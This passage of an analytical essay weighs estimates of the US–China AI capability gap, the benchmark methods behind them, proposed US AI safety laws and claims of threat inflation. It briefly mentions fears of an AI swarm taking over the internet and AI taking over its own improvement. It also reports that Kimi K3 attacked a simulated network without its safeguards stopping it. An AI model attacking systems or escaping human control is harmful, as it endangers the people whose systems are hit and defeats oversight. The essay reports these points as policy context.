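These proposals would do more than make companies publish documents, so the China argument has more force against them than it had against SB 53. Waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act, like testing before release under SB 1047, would delay a company's models, but the delays would not accumulate from one model to the next. Under a limit on the growth of capabilities, a company would lose more ground each year. If only the United States imposed the SAFE AI Act's limit and kept it in place, China would eventually catch up. A sensible version would tie the limit to the size of the American lead, as Amodei's essay does, or to what China agreed to do.

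Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, at least ten months after the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm could take over the internet. The draft has one Republican backer. Trump can veto any of the bills, so unless supporters win two-thirds of both chambers, they will have to persuade a president who has called the danger a hoax.

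Anthropic's own draft bill surprised people who had read Amodei's essay. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the draft lets governments block a model only when catastrophe is imminent, Anthropic needs to explain how that fits with wanting governments to control the pace of AI, since by then it would be too late to do so.

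### Amodei's condition for a pause

Amodei's November essay was tougher than the leaked draft. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. But he rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On that reasoning, he could support a pause only if China verifiably joined it.

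He made one exception, writing that he believed AI could be built safely but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise concerns Anthropic and contains no condition about China. It also depends heavily on Amodei's judgement that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A reader who thinks losing control is more likely than Amodei does could accept everything he writes about China and still want to stop.

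The China argument had its clearest effect on the content of Amodei's plan. Without it he would have had no reason to limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead, or to attach chip controls that made Beijing less willing to talk. Its effect on Trump is harder to judge. On 13 September he gave the lead over China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown, but someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would reject one anyway. He had also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese companies the year before.

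Despite the argument, the two governments set up the hotline, and members of Congress wrote stricter bills than any they had proposed in 2023. Anthropic also delayed its next training run in November by at least six weeks, though by Amodei's estimate the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead.

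## How large the capability gap is and how it is measured

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Other estimates published in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and Stanford University's annual report on AI gives the gap as 2.7 percent. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things, and the premise that the margin is thin looks strong or weak depending on which figure a reader picks.

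### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates each model's capability, along with each benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50 percent) and slope (how sharply scores rise as capability improves). This lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

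Epoch measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and counting back to when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Averaged over every day since 2023, the gap was seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

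These figures stop in December 2025, when the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in April, more than a point higher, so the gap in mid-December was about eight months. Small changes in the scores can change that estimate considerably. When Epoch recalculated the index in 2026, o3 rose to 147.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December, rose from 144.6 to 146.5. That put V3.2 within a point of o3, which counts as a match under the one-point rule, so the recalculated December gap is shorter than eight months.

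The gap also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day each day until Chinese developers release a better model, then drops. A measurement taken in the week of a strong Chinese release will therefore be smaller than Epoch's average.

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models is a close substitute for comparing Chinese and American ones, because the strongest open-weight models in its data are Chinese and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an American model unless the American model was clearly better after allowing for error in the scores. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of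 progress at the rate Epoch AI calculates for the frontier since September 2024, 14 points a year.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

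CAISI borrows a method from exam research, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out to e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

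CAISI reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

"Triple" is a rounded figure. In a later report, CAISI equated 400 points with ten times the odds, which would make the factor about 14.

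If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times DeepSeek's, it would have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and a 58 percent chance on one that DeepSeek solves one time in ten. But on a task that DeepSeek solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8 percent of the time, so two models can differ greatly in capability and still score nearly the same on an easy test.

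The eight-month figure comes instead from comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which performed about as well and was then about eight months old. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, so 261 of the 460 points between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 reflect American progress over 11 weeks. If the leader speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays at eight months. Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he estimates a smaller lag than before but adds that "the months are denser now".

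CAISI's next result showed a smaller gap of six months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The evidence came from a leaderboard, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 39 points (2.7 percent) more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0.

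The leaderboard ranks chatbots by asking people to compare two answers and vote for the better one. It uses Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a lead of d points gives the higher-rated side this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 would win about 56 of every hundred votes against Dola-Seed-2.0. Stanford's data support a real but modest preference for Opus 4.6.

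The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the leaderboard's operators could add or subtract 1,000 points from every model without changing anything about the models:

| Ratings | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Lead in percent | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7 | 56 percent |
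| 1,000 points lower | 503 | 464 | 8.4 | 56 percent |
| 1,000 points higher | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6 | 56 percent |

Dividing GPT-5.5's CAISI score of 1,260 by DeepSeek's 800 gives a lead of 57.5 percent, which is equally meaningless.

Even on its own terms, the series doesn't show the gap steadily closing. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 trailed the best American model by 0.4 percent, or about six points, and China was further behind a year later. Stanford's stronger evidence for near-parity is that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025.

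User votes and test scores can both be right even when they differ. Most people ask a chatbot for things that any leading model does well, such as a polite email or a summary, and then vote on tone or layout. Those votes may be useful to a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, but a defence ministry would learn little from them about whose model can break into a power grid.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

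DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's tests made it look like a model from eight months earlier. The nine benchmarks on which CAISI tested V4 Pro show where the extra six months came from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
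| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
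| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 percentage points on the top three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report. It led by an average of four points on the other six, and DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of those six.

There are at least two explanations. The maths tests are too easy to separate models that score above 95 percent, so they would show near-parity however large the real gap was. Developers may also have tuned their models to well-known public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI thinks something like this is likely, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. The company placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6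 on an unpublished software test.

Independent indexes disagree for similar reasons. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 argues that it is a decent guide to everyday usefulness but not to general capability.

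### Objections to CAISI's private tests

Keeping PortBench private makes it harder to cheat on, but it also means outsiders can't inspect the tasks or look for mistakes in the marking. As of May, CAISI had published only a short description of it. CAISI also belongs to the department that administers export controls, so its officials might be glad to find that China is still well behind. This possible bias is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

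The lag also depends on CAISI's choice to weight its five subjects equally, although some have more tests than others. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, the three with wide gaps carry half the weight, while the three maths tests share a fifth. CAISI's full calculation adds older benchmarks, which reduces this effect, but a different and equally defensible weighting would give a different lag.

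Another objection is that the American companies, unlike the Chinese ones, may have been able to see the private test questions. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which might have exposed the questions to those companies. Nobody has shown that either company made use of such access. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so it compared a Chinese model that anyone can download with versions of American models that the public can't use.

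CAISI has reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. One of the three wide gaps appeared on a hacking benchmark that CAISI has made public. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, described a similar pattern in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), saying that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools.

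The best outside check comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, an American model four months older, on 70 short tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so it found that the Chinese models were behind but catching up.

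AISI's results also suggest that the lag is larger on longer tasks, though AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. If the pattern holds, short exam questions will understate the American lead in work that takes a person days.

### Unreleased models and the time China needs to catch up

Almost all of these comparisons use announced models, and American companies sometimes hold back their best ones. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, a model of similar ability for general use, followed in early June, so for about three and a half months Anthropic may have had a model well ahead of anything the public could use. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories do much more safety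 testing before release, which could add another month to the true gap.

The published gap can mislead people about the effects of safety rules. If a law made American companies test their finished models for an extra month before release, the published gap would shrink by up to a month, while the companies' researchers kept using the stronger models in private. A critic could then cite the smaller gap as proof that regulation had helped China catch up, even if American research had not slowed.

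Estimates in months are also backward-looking, since they give the age of the American model that China has just matched. Scaling01 distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady pace. But scaling01 projects from trend lines that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is roughly twice the backward-looking gap.

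For a unilateral pause, the forward-looking gap is the better measure because it estimates how long Chinese developers would need to match the best current American model if American developers stopped there. The projected gap was 11 months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on this projection a six-month pause starting then would have ended with Chinese developers still five months from matching it. The projection assumes that they would keep up their pace with no new American models to learn from. It also extends trend lines fitted to a small number of releases, so the 11-month estimate is much less certain than a measured lag.

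### Compute

The American lead in compute is much wider than the lead in models. Caixin, summarising the AI Index, reports that the United States has 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's. But the count of data centres does not account for their size, and the private investment figure excludes Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

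Chips are a better measure of the gap. The Institute for Progress projects that in 2026 China would get about 8 percent of the new AI compute added by the United States and China if there were no legal chip sales to China, or about 11 percent if it received all the licensed H200s.

Training runs show a similar imbalance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5 and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2, about a sixteenth as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative. Under Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, a sixteenfold advantage would put DeepSeek 14 to 29 months behind, but the measured gap in late 2025 was eight months or less. Chinese developers may use chips more efficiently, learn from American models or build models that do better on benchmarks than in practice. These possibilities make it risky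 to infer the gap between models from the gap in chips.

Compute would still matter if the models were equally good, because it also determines how many copies a country can run. A country with ten times the chips could put roughly ten times as many AI agents to work on research or cyberdefence.

China's position is improving, though. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. According to Fortune (2026), the model performed in July about as well as American models released in February. But Yu says that different Chinese chips often need different software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each.

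### Adoption and robots

China is ahead on some measures of use. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to models from many companies. It processed about 85 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), China Daily reports. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third, and models from Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi were also in the top ten. A year earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek was behind American models in adoption, but that global use of Chinese models was rising quickly.

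OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers are developers who can switch models easily and so care about price. The price advantage of Chinese models also depends on the comparison. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

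China also installs more robots than the United States and produces more of the most cited AI research, with 41 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Its lead in robots is mostly in factories and is weak evidence about its frontier models. The AI Index found that robots succeeded at 89.4 percent of tasks in simulation but only 12 percent in real homes, so neither country yet has the general-purpose household robot that better AI might make possible.

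China took the lead in factories and on OpenRouter with weaker models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on goals other than frontier capability to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

The Epoch and CAISI figures cover models released up to June. More recent estimates are less thorough and point in different directions.

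A September report by Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same month, the China scholar Samm Sacks called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reports the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its figures as 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the gap had fallen to about 3 percent. A percentage makes more sense for a test with a true zero, where a model can get no answers right, than for an Elo rating, but the size of the gap still depends on how hard the test is. On CAISI's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 percent behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond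 and 44 percent behind on PortBench. The fall from 9 to 3 percent is good evidence that Chinese models improved on whatever Bloomberg's analysts were tracking, but converting it into months requires knowing how quickly American scores were rising on the same tests.

By late November, some writers expected the gap to widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stressed that the United States has three frontier champions while China has dozens of strong developers. Comparing only each country's best model misses that depth. If one leading Chinese company ran short of chips or money, another could take its place.

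A reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models is four to nine months for autumn 2026. Frontier AI laws might delay American developers by a few days or weeks, which is much less than the lead. A unilateral six-month pause might be longer than the lead. If the pause did not also slow Chinese developers, it would turn a four-month American lead into a two-month Chinese one, but it would only reduce a nine-month lead to three months.

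## How public estimates of China's lag have shifted, and the charge of threat inflation

Between 2023 and 2026, people with influence on American AI policy put China anywhere from three years behind the United States to level with it. Some of this variation reflects real progress in Chinese models. Critics of the China argument suspect that some of it reflects what the speakers wanted from Washington, which political scientists would call threat inflation.

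### Estimates from 2023 to September 2025

In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that China lagged by at least two or three years. That was the year's best-documented estimate, but it turned out to be too high. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has not exceeded 14 months at any point since the start of 2023. Eric Schmidt and Mike Rounds gave no figure.

In 2024, public estimates of China's lag still rarely included numbers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a July 2024 study of policy debate in the two countries, said only that most Chinese language models "lag quite a bit behind", though it noted progress.

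DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, the new White House AI czar, said that R1 showed the race was "very competitive" and that Trump was right to rescind an order which had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence that the race was competitive, but it didn't show that Biden's order had slowed American companies down. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

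Dario Amodei thought people were "way overreacting" to DeepSeek. He told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, that the company's low costs fitted a trend the industry already knew, and he compared its model with American ones trained six to twelve months earlier. He thought the real news was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. He still called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He proposed widening the American lead with export controls, then using part of it for safety. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that to make its own systems safe. His September 2026 plan grew out of the same idea.

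By May 2025, senators of both parties were talking about a race with China without saying how close it was. Abiri quotes the Republican Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China") from the hearing where Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick portrayed China as weak in AI. After CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, he announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

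### Jensen Huang's week

In late October 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference in Washington that America could lose the AI race, "but we are well ahead today". On 5 November he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) includes all three remarks.

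Explaining his prediction, Huang complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) also lists Western cynicism and export restrictions as reasons. Trump had just met Xi Jinping and kept the ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion.

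Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* treats the later statement as a retreat. Huang did withdraw his prediction, but the retreat was small because he also cut his estimate of the US lead from several months to nanoseconds.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking the next day. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56 percent of the problems on a test of real software faults, against 67 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older. It solved 40 percent of one set of hacking challenges, against 74 percent for GPT-5, but did slightly better than GPT-5 on a school mathematics competition.

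### Kimi K3 and the lead that was "gone"

Moonshot announced a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

Axios relied mainly on Arena, a site that ranks models by comparing their answers. K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. That supports Axios's narrower claim that K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago".

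Moonshot's own results support the same conclusion. scaling01 counts 35 benchmarks that the company published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Developers usually choose tests that favor their own products, yet K3 failed to beat the best American model on most of these.

Some analysts were as impressed as Axios. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months.

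On 23 July, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 to be "significantly below" the best American models at hacking.

The ExploitBench test uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each one into a working attack, progressing from a simple crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32 percent overall, ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached code execution, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model with even a 7 percent chance on each task would have reached code execution at least once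 about 95 percent of the time.

The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used on earlier Chinese models. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that completes the attack a third of the time would still succeed at most once in about 10% of ten-attempt tests.

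The testers listed other limits. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American models ran with safeguards off.

The biggest limit of the joint results is that they measure hacking, so they can't refute a result about building websites. CAISI had also already found an unusually wide gap in hacking when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The joint results do show that American models still led in hacking, but Scaling01's lag estimates of 1.5 and 5.3 months are a better guide to K3's general ability.

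A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. K3 broke through a small, weakly defended network on its own at least once, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. A hospital with poor security would have reason to worry about K3 regardless of how capable Fable 5 was.

### How to tell inflation from a warning

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays prompted largely by the Iraq war, defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of it, any one of which is enough:

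- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- a double standard, with weaker evidence accepted when it makes the threat look worse
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from his weapons

Neither definition requires the speaker to be lying. Rosenberg's (2025) *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate. She distinguishes them from people who misjudge a threat and from people who sincerely think it is huge and appeal to fear to get something done. She concedes that these groups are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intent.

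Outsiders can still test a public statement in two ways. If it described a greater threat than the speaker's evidence at the time supported, it was inflated, whatever the motive. If the speaker also described the threat as larger or smaller depending on the policy they wanted, while the evidence stayed much the same, it is more likely that they exaggerated to support that policy. The same tests work in reverse for someone who plays a threat down.

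The table applies them to the record. The measured gaps for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI's index, which did not exist when the earliest speakers made their claims. The 2026 gaps combine several sources, including CAISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models.

| Date | Speaker | Claim about China | Measured gap | Policy the speaker favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Eric Schmidt | A pause would "simply benefit China" | At most 14 months | No pause, guardrails set by industry |
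| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | At most 14 months | Regulation |
| July 2024 | *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* | Most models "lag quite a bit behind" | 14 months in May, then less | Better-informed talks between the two countries |
| January 2025 | David Sacks | Race "very competitive" | At least 4 months | Repeal of Biden's AI order |
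| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei | DeepSeek comparable to American models 6 to 12 months old | At least 4 months | Tighter export controls |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | American lead "not wide and is narrowing" | At least 4 months | Preemption, fair use for training data |
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | 5½ months | Reliance on American AI |
| October 2025 | Jensen Huang | America "well ahead today" | 6½ months | More energy, wider sales of American AI |
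| 5 November 2025 | Jensen Huang | "Going to win", then "nanoseconds behind" | 6½ months | Fewer state rules, access to the Chinese market |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months behind | 4 to 8 months | No overregulation |
| July 2026 | Axios | American lead "gone" | 1½ to 5 months | None |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | "We're leading China" | 4 to 9 months | No slowdown |
| September 2026 | Samm Sacks, China scholar | Gap "narrow and fragile" | 4 to 9 months | Less reliance on the idea of rivalry |
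| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind | 4 to 9 months | Slowdown, with export controls |

### What the test finds

Huang's remark is the clearest case of inflation in the table. He presented a Chinese victory as certain, then withdrew the prediction within hours, so he can hardly have had evidence that it was certain. No new model appeared between "well ahead" and "going to win", though the continued chip ban had given him a new grievance. A country can be ahead today and still lose, and Chinese energy subsidies are a real advantage, but these points only justify saying "China could win", which is close to what he had told the Washington conference.

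In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). His estimate is more defensible than his critics might expect. It included both of the lags that CAISI reported between May and July and, if anything, put China slightly further behind than Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models did. His warning about regulation is weaker, because laws like SB 53 delay developers by days or weeks.

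Sacks also kept the same policy when his estimate of the gap changed. He opposed regulation in January 2025 on the grounds that the race was close, and in June 2026 on the grounds that America had a lead to protect. Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026 because, he said, America was winning, while Huang had complained about state rules because he said America was going to lose. If the recommendation is the same whatever the size of the gap, it doesn't depend on the gap.

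Lutnick's statement erred in the other direction. A reader who took "trailing far behind" as a description of China would have underestimated it, because CAISI had tested only DeepSeek, which by then was no longer China's best developer. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3.1 model scored 138.5, while a model Alibaba had released in July scored 145.3. Ten weeks after Lutnick's statement, Trump cited a race with America's adversaries to justify his order against state AI laws. Both statements can be true, but the administration stressed American dominance when promoting American products and the rivalry when attacking state laws, even though the measured gap had grown in the meantime from five and a half months to about eight.

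The Axios headline claimed more than the article's evidence supported. But Axios did not use it to push a policy, and noted that tougher safety rules could slow American companies while looser ones could allow the release of dangerous capabilities. A news outlet's interest in dramatic headlines is probably enough to explain the overstatement.

People who favour regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Toner, Xiao and Ding wanted rules and reported a lag that was too long. In November 2026 Amodei wanted a slowdown, which is easier to defend when the lead is large, and the top of his range was higher than any recent measurement of released models. Neither seems to have deliberately understated China's progress. Toner, Xiao and Ding gave their sources and reasons, and Amodei had used much the same range for DeepSeek in early 2025, before he called for a slowdown.

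In Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile". She also told Transformer that people should ask "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" Her estimate deserves extra weight because a narrow gap doesn't help her case for questioning the rivalry.

### Is the race an American construction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, objects to more than exaggerated estimates of the lag. In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of two countries racing to AGI is largely an American one. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out the evidence in a 2025 essay for The Wire China.

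They argue that China is not racing towards AGI. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers don't expect it soon, the leadership has not made it a national goal, and there is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Official plans mainly aim to spread AI through ordinary industries. American companies are racing one another to AGI, they write, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The companies cite the race when they ask for energy, copyright exemptions and relief from state laws.

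Transformer's article draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and it traces claims of an AI race with China back to 2017. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Biden's officials used the race to justify cutting off China's supply of chips, while Trump's used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Transformer, too, has a side in this dispute. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that has funded much work on catastrophic AI risk and has close links with Anthropic.

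The strongest part of this case concerns the Chinese government. China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer points out that Beijing has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state effort would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

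The case is weaker on Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that the companies invest a fraction of what American laboratories do, which is true, but they have still stayed within months of the frontier. The American story also began with a Chinese document, the 2017 plan in which Beijing set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

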